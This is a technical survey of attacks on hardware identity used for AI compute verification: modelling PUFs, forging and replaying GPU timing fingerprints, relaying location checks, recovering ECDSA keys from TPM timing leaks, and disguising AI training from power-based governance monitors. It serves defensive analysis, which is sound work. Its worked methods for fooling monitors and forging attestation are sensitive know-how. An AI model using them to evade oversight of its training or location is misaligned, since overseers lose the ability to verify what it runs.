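A chip's power use can reveal more than its inconsistency. Each chain stores its answer in a small circuit, and the current the chip draws depends on how many of these circuits hold a 1. If a PUF with three chains outputs 1, either one chain answered 1 or all three did, and the XOR output is the same in both cases. A power measurement could distinguish them, and if all three answered 1, the attacker would know every chain's answer. With more chains, the count seldom determines the individual answers, but it is a simple sum, which a program can fit much more easily than an XOR. Other researchers have used timing in attacks on PUFs, although Gao and colleagues note that this takes expensive equipment.

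Gao and colleagues' own attack, MLMSA, trains one neural network to predict the response, the power use and the consistency of the answers together. The extra tasks help the network find the structure that all three share. They tested it on simulated PUFs with 128 stages per chain, and these results show how much each kind of information helps:

| Number of chains | Information besides the responses | Challenges used for training | New responses predicted correctly |
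|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | none | 1.2 million | 50.0% |
| 10 | consistency | 600,000 | 96.1% |
| 30 | power | 600,000 | 91.9% |
| 30 | power and consistency | 600,000 | 89.8% |

The network in the first row is an earlier kind that uses only responses, and it did no better than chance. With consistency data, MLMSA modelled ten chains reliably and twelve in one attempt out of five. Most of these attacks took less than an hour on an ordinary personal computer.

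The result for 30 chains is much less convincing as a prediction about real hardware. Gao and colleagues simulated the power measurements by counting the chains that output 1, so the attacker always had the exact count. In a real measurement, electrical noise would make it hard to tell 15 ones from 16. They say the power attack still needs testing on silicon. A PUF with 30 chains would also hardly work, since chains that are each 97 per cent consistent would repeat their combined output only about 58 per cent of the time.

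The evidence on consistency is better. Gao and colleagues built virtual PUFs from the measured speeds of circuits on 217 real chips, and predicted about 95 per cent of the responses of a ten-chain version after training on 1.5 million challenges. They also found that measuring each response more times can make up for having fewer challenges. With 600,000 challenges, the attack on an eight-chain version failed when they measured each response 10, 20, 30 or 40 times, but reached 97.7 per cent accuracy when they measured it 50 times.

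### Removing the inconsistency doesn't remove the weakness

One defence is to make the answers more consistent by having the chip measure each answer many times internally and output the majority result. *A Low-Dimension High-Fidelity Reliability Representation for Reliability-based Machine Learning Modeling* (Li and Zhuang, 2024) tested this on real chips and found that existing attacks rarely succeeded once the chip took 50 or more measurements per answer.

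Li and Zhuang suspected that the attacks were failing because the neural networks had a separate output for every possible count of 1s. Attacking a highly consistent PUF takes many repetitions, which means too many outputs to learn. They therefore described the consistency with fewer numbers, and report that their new attack succeeded even against PUFs that used many votes.

Another defence is to prevent the PUF from answering the same challenge twice. Sayadi and colleagues found a way around this that would work even if the PUF were perfectly consistent. Their attacker submits a challenge and then 16 near neighbours, each of which reverses the sign of a single Φ, usually by changing two adjacent bits of the challenge. If many of the neighbours give a different answer, one of the chains was probably close to a tie. Reversing one Φ shifts Δ slightly, as noise did in the earlier attack, so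 the attacker can see whether it crosses zero.

In simulations of perfectly consistent 64-stage PUFs, this attack modelled each of 16 chains with 93.6 to 94.8 per cent accuracy. On a real configurable chip with nine chains, the accuracy was about 96 per cent per chain. The computation took minutes, but collecting the chip's answers took about 57 hours.

These figures are for individual chains, but the verifier sees only the XOR of the chains' outputs. If errors in different chains are independent, sixteen models that are each 94 per cent accurate would predict the combined answer only about 56 per cent of the time, and nine models at 96 per cent about 75 per cent of the time. Neither set would pass as the genuine device without further work, but such models are a good starting point because the attacker has already separated the chains. Sayadi and colleagues also fitted all the chains together,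 using both the responses and the results from neighbouring challenges. This predicted 93 per cent of the combined answers of a simulated ten-chain PUF, which is a more direct measure of success than accuracy on individual chains.

Scrambling the challenge with a one-way function before it reaches the PUF would stop an attacker from choosing neighbouring challenges. Sayadi and colleagues point out that it wouldn't stop an attacker from repeating a challenge, so that would need a separate defence. All of these measures make the circuit's unknowns harder to observe without increasing their number. An attacker who finds another way to observe them would still have only a few hundred or a few thousand weights to work out.

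### Memory cells that tell you nothing about each other

In SRAM PUFs, by contrast, the imbalances that decide whether a memory cell starts at 0 or 1 lie mostly within that cell. If the cells are independent, an attacker who learns how 500 of 1,000 cells start up learns nothing about the other 500. More computing power or a better learning method wouldn't help, because there is no pattern to find. Rührmair and colleagues say their attacks don't apply to SRAM PUFs.

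Real cells may be slightly predictable. For example, if 60 per cent of a chip's cells tend to start at 1, the best guess for any cell is 1, and it is right 60 per cent of the time. That leaves about 0.74 bits of min-entropy per cell, so it would take about 1,086 such cells to provide 800 bits. If neighbouring cells also influence each other, the total is lower, and the only way to find out by how much is to measure many chips.

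A device normally uses the start-up pattern to make a secret key, and the pattern never leaves the chip. A few cells start differently each time, but the key has to be exactly the same. A *fuzzy extractor* therefore first corrects the errors, using data saved at enrolment, and then condenses the corrected pattern into a shorter key that looks random. The saved data, called *helper data*, needn't be secret, but it does reveal some information about the pattern.

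For example, suppose three cells read 101 at enrolment. The device picks either 000 or 111 at random, say 111, and compares it with the cells' values position by position, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result, 010, is the helper data.

Later the last cell changes, so the cells read 100. The device combines this reading with the helper data in the same way and gets 110. The only patterns it could have picked at enrolment were 000 and 111, and 110 is closer to 111. The device then combines 111 with the helper data to recover the original 101.

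An attacker who reads the helper data, 010, knows that the cells originally read either 010 or 101, which leaves one unknown bit instead of three. Practical error-correcting codes are more efficient, but they all leak some information this way, and noisier cells require helper data that reveals more.

### How much a leak can take away

A leak of λ bits about a secret lowers its min-entropy by at most λ bits, on average over the possible leaks. If an attacker who sees the leak can guess the secret with probability p, someone who hasn't seen it could guess its contents, with at least a 1 in 2^λ chance of being right, and then do what the attacker does. Their chance of guessing the secret would be at least p ÷ 2^λ. The leak can therefore multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 2^λ, which is the same as removing at most λ bits of min-entropy.

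If an SRAM pattern has 800 bits of min-entropy and its helper data reveals 500, at least 300 bits remain. If a side channel then leaks another 100 bits, at least 200 are left, which is more than a 128-bit key needs. If it leaks 200 instead, only 100 may be left, so a full-strength 128-bit key is no longer guaranteed.

The second step of the fuzzy extractor has a cost of its own. The remaining unpredictability is spread unevenly over a long pattern, and turning it into a key that looks uniformly random uses some of it up. The standard guarantee for this step is:

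longest key = remaining min-entropy − 2 × log₂(1/ε) + 2

Here ε is the largest advantage that anyone could have in telling the key from a truly random one. A designer who accepts an ε of 2⁻³² loses 62 bits, and one who insists on 2⁻⁶⁴ loses 126. For the same SRAM pattern, this gives:

| Leaked through the side channel | Min-entropy left | Longest key if ε is 2⁻³² | Longest key if ε is 2⁻⁶⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
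| 0 bits | 300 bits | 238 bits | 174 bits |
| 46 bits | 254 bits | 192 bits | 128 bits |
| 100 bits | 200 bits | 138 bits | 74 bits |
| 200 bits | 100 bits | 38 bits | none |

So a leak of 100 bits is tolerable under the looser standard but not under the stricter one, which allows only 46. Many practical designs use an ordinary cryptographic hash for this step and assume it behaves like a random function. This avoids most of the loss, but it replaces a mathematical guarantee with an assumption.

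An attacker may still lack the key when the guarantee no longer holds. With 100 bits of min-entropy left, the best single guess at the pattern has only about one chance in 10³⁰ of being right. When the unknowns are independent, the secret weakens in proportion to the leak, whereas in an arbiter PUF a few thousand leaked bits can be enough to predict the rest.

The limit depends on how much information a leak contains about the secret, which can be much less than the size of the recording. A timing trace of several megabytes might contain only 20 bits about the secret, and the rest would be noise or facts about the workload. Underestimating a leak is more dangerous than overestimating it. If a device leaks a different 20 bits of a 300-bit secret each time it rebuilds its key, an attacker who watches 15 times could collect the whole secret.

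### Physically cloning an SRAM PUF

An attacker with laboratory equipment can also make a second chip with the same pattern. Lachner lists physical cloning among the successful attacks on SRAM PUFs, and Helfmeier and colleagues demonstrated it in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013). They needed physical access to the silicon and a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and rebuild tiny structures on a chip. They used the beam to alter another chip's memory cells so that chip gave the same start-up response as the original.

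They reproduced the response without reproducing the random variation that caused it. Copying the exact imbalance of every transistor would be far harder, but an SRAM cell reduces that imbalance to a 0 or a 1, and a clone only has to match that value. This makes cloning easier than "physically unclonable" suggests. The attacker still has to know how the original cells start up before editing the copies, so this is not cloning from partial knowledge.

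The fuzzy extractor relaxes that requirement a little. Suppose a device uses 1,000 unbiased cells and can correct up to 100 errors. An attacker who has read 800 cells can guess the other 200 and will get about 100 wrong. This is close to the device's limit, so the attacker can recover the key with the public helper data after a few attempts. The attacker also knows which values are guesses, and a decoding method that uses this information might recover the key from fewer cells.

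At that point the attacker rarely needs a second chip. If the verifier checks only a key made from the cells, the attacker can calculate the key in software and use it on any computer. An ion beam is worth using only if the verifier also requires a chip of the right kind that produces the pattern itself.

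## Could a GPU's timing fingerprint be copied from leaked measurements?

A GPU's timing fingerprint can be copied if it is a fixed table of delays. Anyone who can run a program on the card for a couple of minutes can copy the whole table, and a small part of it is enough to pass a lenient check. A fingerprint that changes with a seed the verifier chooses is harder to copy. Nobody has shown either how to predict one for a GPU or that prediction is impossible.

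### Who can measure the fingerprint

Watching a neighbour's AI job does not reveal the card's map of delays. Alpay and Başaran's probe times its own reads from one SM at a time, while every other copy of the program waits. A neighbour's job uses many SMs at once, and an outsider sees only a slowdown in their own program. Alpay and Başaran say that even finding out which SM another program runs on would need a contention channel, which they did not measure.

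A customer who rents the card can run the probe themselves, without observing another user. The delays are a property of the card, so customers who rent it in different months get the same map of delays.

One pass of the measurement reads each of 256 lines of memory 8,192 times from each of the L40's 142 SMs, which makes about 298 million reads. At an average of 278 cycles per read and a clock speed of 2.49 GHz, that comes to about 33 seconds, or a little over two minutes for the four passes that Alpay and Başaran made. Their program that recognises SMs needed only 256 reads of each line from each SM, and one pass with that many would take about a second.

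Some fingerprints are already public. Alpay and Başaran published their measurements of cards from the rental marketplace Vast.ai, as did Tee and Happel.

A customer with access to just one part of a GPU can copy only that part of the map. If the operator has divided the GPU with MIG, for example, a customer can start the probe only on their own SMs and would learn nothing directly about the others.

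Fingerprints taken through a browser are even easier to collect, since any web page the user visits can run the test. Swift describes a hypothetical bank that records how a customer's phone speeds up and slows down, then asks for a new recording when a payment looks suspicious. Swift acknowledges that a thief could intercept a recording and send it to the bank to pass as the customer. A thief's own web page could presumably take the recording without intercepting anything, since the project began as a way to track website visitors secretly.

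### Rebuilding an L40's map from part of it

Alpay and Başaran did not try to forge a map. The calculations below use their figures to estimate how good a forgery would be.

The L40's map has 142 × 256, or 36,352, entries. The formula that adds adjustments for the SM and the slice to the overall average needs only 397 independent numbers. It accounts for 87 per cent of the variation, and its typical error is 6.85 cycles, which implies that the entries have a standard deviation of about 19 cycles.

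The extra term for how particular SMs and slices interact gives each SM and each slice a second number, bringing the total to about 790 numbers. The formula then accounts for 98 per cent of the variation, which implies a typical error of about 2.7 cycles. An attacker could therefore store a close approximation of the map in about 2 per cent of the space the full map needs.

Those errors assume that the attacker fitted the formula to the whole table. Someone with fewer entries would do worse. As an invented example, suppose a leak gives three delays:

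- SM A reads from slice 1 in 270 cycles.
- SM A reads from slice 2 in 262 cycles.
- SM B reads from slice 1 in 295 cycles.

Slice 2 is 8 cycles faster than slice 1 for SM A. If the same is true for SM B, then SM B reads from slice 2 in 287 cycles. An attacker who knows one complete row and one complete column can fill in the rest of the table this way. But each prediction relies on three measured entries that don't fit the formula exactly, so the typical error is about 13.7 cycles, twice the error of a fit to the whole table.

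More entries reduce the error, as the table shows.

| What the attacker has | Typical error in cycles | Correlation with the real map |
|---|---|---|
| One row and one column (397 entries) | 13.7 | 0.82 |
| 2,272 entries spread evenly, simple formula | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| Simple formula fitted to the whole table | 6.85 | 0.93 |
| Formula with the extra term, fitted to the whole table | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| A complete copy measured on the card | less than 0.4 | above 0.999 |

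The 2,272 entries in the second row are about 6 per cent of the table. In principle, they would also be enough to fit the extra term, which would lower the error to about 3 cycles.

The leak has to include at least one entry for every SM and every slice, because the attacker can't use the formula to calculate an adjustment without data on that SM or slice. The L40's symmetry loosens this requirement, because an attacker who has measured one SM can guess the average delay of the nearly identical SM 72 places away.

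Whether a forgery passes depends on how high a correlation the verifier requires. The average delays of the SMs on the two L40s had a correlation of 0.63, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject the second L40, but it would accept a map rebuilt from 6 per cent of the entries. A threshold of 0.999 would reject every forgery in the table except the complete copy.

A verifier could also limit the size of the differences. The average delay of an SM drifted by less than 0.4 cycles during an hour at full load, on both the L40 and an RTX 5090. If the verifier allows each entry a typical difference of 0.4 cycles, the simple formula's typical difference is 17 times the limit and the better formula's is about 7 times the limit.

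With this stricter test, the verifier might reject the genuine card, because the drift figure is an average for each SM and individual entries may move more. Alpay and Başaran's program for recognising SMs failed when the load on the card changed, which suggests that individual entries had shifted, though they don't report by how much. Alpay and Alpay found more stability within a single run on an RTX PRO 6000. With 60 to 90 gibibytes of its memory in use, the complete map always had a correlation of at least 0.9998 with the first one. They did not test whether the entries stay that stable after the card restarts.

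The part of the map that is hard to rebuild is also the part that a genuine card reproduces least reliably. If the verifier uses the stable averages instead, forgery becomes much easier, because there are only 142 of them and the simple formula reproduces them exactly when the attacker has fitted it to the whole table.

These calculations matter mainly when a leak gives an attacker only part of the map. Someone who has rented the card can save all of it, which would take about 73 kilobytes at two bytes per entry.

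### Replaying a fixed map

Suppose the hospital's provider enrols an L40, measures its map, then sells the card and runs the medical model on a cheaper machine. When the hospital asks for a new map, the provider's software sends the saved one, with a little random variation added so that no two replies are identical. The hospital receives only numbers, so it can't tell the altered copy from a new measurement, and the provider doesn't have to build anything that behaves like the L40.

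In Alpay and Alpay's scheme, the customer starts the probe, so a dishonest operator would have to recognise it and change its results. The operator is well placed to do this because the probe's code is public, and both the program and its results pass through an operating system and driver that the operator controls.

Alpay and Alpay's certificate contains SHA-256 hashes of the probe's code, its settings, a summary of the delays and the archive of raw data. Matching hashes show that the summary hasn't changed since the certificate was made. They don't show which machine produced the numbers, because anyone can calculate a hash. An operator could invent a summary and make a valid certificate for it.

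Alpay and Alpay consider the threat of replaying another machine's evidence, but they don't describe a fresh random number from the verifier. Including such a number in the hash would show only that someone had calculated the hash recently, because the operator could still calculate it over an old map.

Asking for a few randomly chosen entries each time wouldn't stop an operator who has the whole map, because they could look up any of them. The hospital could instead ask about lines of memory outside the original 256, since the L40's cache holds 786,432 lines. But someone with access to the card could measure every line from every SM in about 53 minutes, using 256 reads for each entry. They might not even need to measure every line, because lines in the same slice should have similar delays.

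A fixed map is still useful against an operator who hasn't prepared a forgery. For example, if a provider moves a job to a different card to balance its load, the map will show the change. Alpay and Alpay say their certificate is not tamper-proof and describe it as a check on cooperative hosts.

### Can the fingerprint stop a relay?

Alpay and Alpay also make a stronger claim about location, based on how quickly a machine answers messages from computers at known places. For the B200 they tested, the fastest round trip was 0.79 milliseconds, which puts whatever answered within 79 km of the computer that sent the message. They recognise that a smuggler could leave another machine (a proxy) in the approved country to answer these messages, but argue that the fingerprint would expose the proxy because it can't reproduce the enrolled card's map.

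This is true only if the proxy doesn't have a copy of the map. In export control, the suspected smuggler is the card's owner, who can measure the map before moving the card and save it on the proxy. The proxy then answers the timing messages from the approved country and supplies the right map from its disk. Both checks pass, even if the card is on another continent or broken.

The owner could also cheat without saving the map. For the B200, the timed replies came from an open network port on the host computer, without involving the GPU. The proxy could answer the timed messages itself and forward the map request to the real card abroad. Measuring one map of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, and the scheme sets no deadline for it, so the verifier would not notice the extra delay. The certificate therefore doesn't prove that the timing evidence and the map it contains came from the same place.

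The hospital faces a different form of the relay problem because it mainly needs to know whether the card did the work, and the card's location matters less. A provider could keep the enrolled L40 connected only to answer fingerprint checks and run the medical model on cheaper hardware. Every check would still be genuine. To prevent this, the hospital would have to tie the check to the computation, which a separate probe does not do.

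### Asking a new question each time

To prevent replay, Tee and Happel made the outcome of their race to a shared counter depend on a seed that the verifier chooses, so a saved answer to one seed should be useless for another. They tested this on eight H200s with 16 seeds, and different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

The seeds must be unpredictable, or the owner could run them in advance and save the answers. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and buying more cards doesn't help because only the enrolled card can give the right answer. If seeds were random 32-bit numbers, running all of them would take almost 400 years.

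Each check uses up one of the seeds recorded before sale, so one check a day for five years needs about 1,826 seeds. Enrolling each seed with eight runs, as in the accuracy test, would occupy each card for nearly 12 hours. The verifier must also protect the records, because a thief who copied them would have the answer to every future check.

The remaining risk is an emulator. The scheme is secure only if nobody can build one that answers in time, and Tee and Happel have not shown that this is the case.

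A simplified race shows why this might fail. Suppose three SMs always take the same time to reach the counter, and the seed adds a known delay to each. The counter starts at 0 and goes up by one at each arrival. All the times are invented.

| SM | Travel time | Delay from seed A | Arrival | Number found | Delay from seed B | Arrival | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
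| 2 | 55 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 10 | 65 | 2 |
| 3 | 47 | 10 | 57 | 1 | 5 | 52 | 1 |

The two seeds give different fingerprints, but the same three travel times determine both. Anyone who learned those times could calculate the fingerprint for every seed. If an H200 behaved this simply, 132 travel times would be enough, and the race would be as easy to model as an arbiter PUF.

On a real GPU, requests that arrive together have to queue, and the order in which the chip serves them may depend on earlier rounds. This could make the race much harder to predict. It could also just add noise, which would not protect the card, because a verifier that accepts noisy timings also accepts an imperfect emulator.

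An attacker would have plenty of data for testing whether the fingerprint can be copied. Someone who rents a card for an hour could record more than 1,200 runs, and an owner could record almost 30,000 a day. Each run consists of many rounds, and each round has an entry from every SM. The attacker could also start from the behaviour of another H200 and learn only how the enrolled card differs.

Tee and Happel suggest creating many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret until they are needed, so that an attacker who can emulate one may still fail the next. The verifier would have to enrol every card with the secret programs before sale, so that the future owner can't watch.

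### How fast the answer has to be

A time limit can help against slow emulators and distant relays. For location, however, the fingerprint itself takes too long. A relay adds one millisecond for every 100 km between the proxy and the real card, while the race takes about 2,900 milliseconds. This table shows how much distance a small change in the running time could hide:

| Change in running time | Share of the 2.9-second run | Distance it could hide |
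|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.03% | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 0.3% | 1,000 km |
| 100 ms | 3.4% | 10,000 km |
| 200 ms | 6.9% | 20,000 km |

If an owner could make the race run 7 per cent faster, the time saved would cover a relay from anywhere in the world, since two places on Earth can be at most about 20,000 kilometres apart. Tee and Happel mention that an owner could gain time by overclocking the card (running it above its normal clock speed) or by writing a more efficient version of the program. They don't report how much the running time varies between runs, which would set the smallest distance the check could detect.

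Shortening the race would help with timing but weaken the identification. A one-millisecond race would have only about 1/2,900 as many rounds, so noise would affect the result much more.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) uses a timed challenge to check that a GPU is running unmodified code. A trusted program on the host's CPU sends the GPU a random challenge, and a checking program on the GPU uses it to calculate a checksum of its own code. If someone has changed the checking program, the checksum will be wrong or late.

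This works only if the program is already as fast as possible, because otherwise an attacker could write a faster version and use the time saved to hide the changes. The running time also has to be predictable. The program should use all the SMs and as many registers as it can, to leave no room for other work. Registers are the GPU's fastest storage, and an attacker who needs more of them must use slower memory, where an access takes about 30 cycles instead of 4.

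By these standards, Tee and Happel's race is at an early stage, since they don't claim to have found the fastest version.

Ivanov and colleagues also put the verifier in the same computer as the GPU, where a message takes about 500 nanoseconds. That makes a relay to another building much easier to notice. But SAGE identifies the software, not the card, because any sufficiently fast GPU of the right kind can give the correct answer. The verifier calculates the correct checksum itself, so it never runs out of challenges. With a fingerprint, however, only the enrolled card should be able to answer, and the verifier can check only the answers it recorded.

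A probe running inside a system like SAGE would be harder to fake, because the verifier would know that its code was running unchanged on a real GPU, but the verifier would have to trust more of the computer. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the GPU's driver is trustworthy and that the attacker has no faster GPU available. They also rely on Intel's SGX to protect the program on the CPU, and a remote verifier would need a key stored in the processor to confirm that SGX was in use.

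*Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) proposes using a PUF's response time as a delay that nobody can skip or shorten by using more computers. This too depends on nobody being able to emulate or physically clone the PUF, and the paper acknowledges that many silicon PUFs are vulnerable to both.

### Forgeries of other timing fingerprints

Nobody seems to have published a forgery of a GPU's device fingerprint. This is only weak evidence that forging one would be difficult, because the fingerprints are new and hardly anyone relies on them yet. Researchers have forged a simpler timing fingerprint, called *clock skew*.

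No two electronic clocks run at exactly the same speed. If a device sends messages at regular intervals, a receiver can measure how fast the sender's clock runs compared with its own. This difference in speed tends to stay fairly constant for one device and vary between devices.

*Cloaking the Clock* (2017) describes an attack on a car security system that uses clock skew. Several small computers in the car send messages over a shared network, and the system raises an alarm if the skew behind a series of messages changes. The attacker controls one of these computers and wants its messages to appear to come from another.

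Suppose the genuine computer is set to send a message every 10,000 microseconds. Its clock runs slightly fast, so the receiver measures 9,999. The attacker's clock runs faster still, and its messages would otherwise arrive every 9,997 microseconds, so the attacker's program waits two microseconds longer before sending each one. The receiver then measures 9,999 again.

The attacker's clock hasn't changed. The security system was meant to measure a physical property, but it could observe only when messages arrived, which software can alter. A probe on an untrusted GPU has a similar weakness, because the verifier receives numbers from the operator's machine and can't observe the delays directly.

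Researchers have also forged clock skew to defeat detectors of fake wireless devices. *Robust Wireless Fingerprinting via Complex-Valued Neural Networks* (2019) notes that checking additional features, such as small timing irregularities, can make forgery harder. Clock skew is a single number, while a GPU map has far more features. Having to match them all would stop an attacker who must adjust each one by hand, but not one who has a recording of them all.

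### Disguising one workload as another

The closest published work to an imitation test on data-centre GPUs concerns the workload fingerprint. If governments one day agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, inspectors would need to know whether a GPU was secretly training a model while its operator claimed to be running one. Two studies have tested whether an operator can disguise training by changing the GPU's power draw.

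Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, placed a current sensor around an H200's power cable. They chose an external sensor because the operator's software controls the GPU's own power readings and could forge them or replay old ones. An operator can't replay saved readings through an external sensor, and has to make the GPU draw current in the right pattern.

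They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and tested each on a classifier trained on the other three but not on that one. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that checks for a brief sign of training raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

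The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, compared with ordinary full training, on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a method closer to enrolment. The detector learned only from recordings of the operator's declared work and raised an alarm at anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a longer test, it found all 188 hidden periods of training, usually within about three seconds.

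The scores for declared work and hidden training overlapped slightly, and the best disguise came close to the threshold. The operators in these tests also didn't adjust their disguises in response to the detector, as a determined operator would. The 99.9 per cent figure therefore applies only to a fixed set of disguises, and a cleverer one might do better.

Enrolment also caused problems. In a smaller test, Kimpson made a reference from a few minutes of recording on one day. It wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the rest of the original run and 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Recording over several days gave much better results.

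These studies show that imitating a workload on real hardware can be difficult and resource-intensive when the verifier owns the measuring instrument. They don't show whether one card can imitate another. Each used a single H200, so neither could test whether two cards running the same program draw current differently.

The most serious failure Kimpson found would also apply to a device fingerprint. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier makes the reference recording, the detector can learn to accept training as normal. It then misses hidden training without raising false alarms that would reveal the fault. The hospital would face a similar risk if it enrolled its card over the network. A provider could send a false map at enrollment and the same map at every later check, so the hospital would never measure the card it was paying for.

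## What happens when the identity is a key stored in the chip?

Someone who learns a chip's private key can copy the chip's identity perfectly and use it on any computer. The thief doesn't have to imitate any noise or meet a deadline, because a signature made with the copied key is as valid as the chip's own. Researchers have extracted such keys from security chips and server processors, in some cases from a leak of only a few bits per signature. In all but one of the cases below, the hardware leaked the key while signing, and none of the keys came from observing an AI model run.

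### How a chip attests

*Attestation* is the process of proving cryptographically what a piece of hardware is and what software it runs. Suppose the hospital's provider runs the medical model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on an Intel server. A check then works roughly like this:

1. The hospital sends a fresh random number.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software in the TEE and puts it in a report with the random number.
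3. A protected program on the processor signs the report with the attestation key. The signed report is called a *quote*.
4. Another protected program has already signed the public half of the attestation key, using a key that belongs to that one processor. Intel calls this the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).
5. The hospital checks Intel's certificate for the PCK, then the PCK's signature on the attestation key, then the attestation key's signature on the report. It also checks that the random number and the software hash are the ones it expects.

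Anyone who holds the PCK can therefore make up an attestation key, approve it, and sign whatever report they like.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs sign their own reports. But Intel says in the documentation for its attestation service that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE. The GPU relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, which sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU and provides the evidence that the GPU can be trusted.

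Many customers want to know only that some genuine chip ran the right code, which is how *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes attestation. The hospital also wants to know which chip ran it, so it has to record the enrolled processor's key and accept no other.

### The number that must stay secret

Many of these signatures use a method called ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The chip holds a private key, d. For each signature it also picks a new random number, k, called the *nonce*. From k it calculates a number r, using arithmetic on an elliptic curve that is easy to do but that nobody knows how to reverse. It then calculates:

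s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Here h is the hash of the message and n is a fixed public number, close to 2²⁵⁶ on the most common curve. "Mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n, and k⁻¹ is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k and divided by n. The signature consists of r and s. An outsider who has the message and the signature knows everything in the equation except k and d.

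One equation with two unknowns doesn't reveal either of them. But anyone who learns k can rearrange it to find the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod n

An example with small numbers shows both steps. Let n = 101, d = 37, k = 15, h = 50 and r = 8. (A real r would come from k and the curve, but this one is arbitrary.) Then h + rd is 346, which leaves a remainder of 43 when divided by 101. The inverse of 15 is 27, because 15 × 27 = 405, which leaves a remainder of 1. Finally, 27 × 43 = 1,161, which leaves a remainder of 50, so s is 50.

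An attacker who learns that k was 15 can calculate ks − h = 750 − 50 = 700, which is 94 modulo 101. The inverse of 8 is 38, and 38 × 94 = 3,572, which is 37 modulo 101. The attacker now knows that the private key d is 37 and can sign anything, even though the chip used that nonce only once and never output d.

### Recovering a key from a few bits of each nonce

A side channel often reveals only part of a nonce. For example, some chips sign slightly faster when the nonce k is unusually small. One such hint reveals little about the private key, but every signature uses the same key, so an attacker can combine hints from many signatures.

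In the toy case, the signature equation rearranges to k = 1 + 85d mod 101. Suppose the attacker can tell from a fast signature only that k lies between 1 and 15. Only 14 of the 100 possible keys would give a nonce in that range: 6, 12, 25, 31, 37, 44, 50, 56, 63, 69, 75, 82, 88 and 94.

The chip then signs a message with hash 30 and produces r = 55 and s = 5, which gives k = 6 + 11d mod 101. If this signature was also fast, its nonce must be between 1 and 15 too. The key 37 gives a nonce of 9, while the other 13 candidates all give nonces of 16 or more, so the key must be 37. Two signatures were enough here, but it would usually take about three, because each fast signature rules out about 85 per cent of the keys.

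Cryptographers call this the *hidden number problem*. If the attacker knows ℓ bits of each nonce, each signature rules out all but about one in 2^ℓ of the remaining keys. A 256-bit key starts with about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, so the attacker needs at least roughly 256/ℓ signatures to narrow them down to one.

Real attackers can't try 2²⁵⁶ keys one at a time, as the toy attacker did with 100, so they use *lattice reduction*. The signature equations describe a regular grid of points, called a lattice, in a space with about as many dimensions as there are signatures. One of these points has the nonces among its coordinates. If all the nonces are small, that point is unusually close to the centre of the grid, and efficient algorithms can find such points.

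Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, ran this attack on 256-bit keys, using only signatures whose nonces appeared to start with a certain number of zeros:

| Leading bits known to be zero | Rough minimum (256/ℓ) | Signatures used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 78 | 92% |
| 8 | 32 | 35 | 100% |
| 12 | 22 | 23 | 100% |

The calculation took two or three seconds in about 30 dimensions and about a minute in 70. At four bits per signature, 78 signatures leak 312 bits, more than the key contains.

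### TPM-FAIL: timing a security chip

Moghimi and colleagues timed signatures from Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips that several proposals for AI agent identity rely on. They tested dedicated chips from three manufacturers and an Intel version that runs as firmware.

Intel's version processed the nonce four bits at a time and skipped any leading groups of zeros. Each skipped group shortened the calculation by about 4 million cycles of the computer's main processor, or about 1.1 milliseconds. An STMicroelectronics chip processed the nonce one bit at a time, and each leading zero shortened the calculation by about 200,000 cycles. That chip had a security certificate that covered timing attacks. A Nuvoton chip showed no such variation, so a TPM can avoid this leak.

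A nonce starts with four zero bits about one time in 16, so an attacker who needs 78 such nonces has to collect about 1,248 signatures. Noisier measurements require more signatures, because the attacker has to throw away the unclear ones.

| Attacker's access | TPM | Signatures | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the machine | Intel | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator of the machine | STMicroelectronics | about 40,000 | 80 minutes |
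| Ordinary user of the machine | Intel | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Remote client | Intel | 44,032 | about 5 hours |

In the remote attack, the target was a virtual private network (VPN) server that proved its identity by signing with an attestation key inside its TPM. The attacker connected repeatedly, timed the replies, and recovered the key, which could be used to pose as the server. Moghimi and colleagues caution that the success rate depends on network noise. The attack works remotely mainly because TPMs are so slow that skipping a few steps changes the reply time by a millisecond or more.

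They also tested the command that a TPM uses to sign attestation reports. It leaked in the same way with a different signature method, ECSchnorr, and they recovered an ECSchnorr key from 1,040 signatures.

If the hospital requested one signature a day and an outsider could time only those, the outsider would need more than three years to collect 1,248. But the provider operates the machine and can request signatures from the TPM all day, so limiting the hospital's requests would not stop the provider.

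### EUCLEAK: copying a login token

The signing time of Infineon's TPM also varied, but Moghimi and colleagues found no way to exploit this. Five years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) exploited a leak in how Infineon's security chips calculate k⁻¹, a different step from the calculation of r that TPM-FAIL exploits. Infineon's software calculates k⁻¹ through a long series of divisions, and the time each one takes depends on the numbers involved.

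Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic field, which shows the individual divisions, and worked backwards from their timing to the number the chip was inverting. Infineon had tried to hide the nonce by first multiplying it by a random number, called a mask, but the mask was only 32 bits long, so Roche could find it by searching. One good recording therefore gives the whole nonce and, from it, the private key, without combining hints from many signatures.

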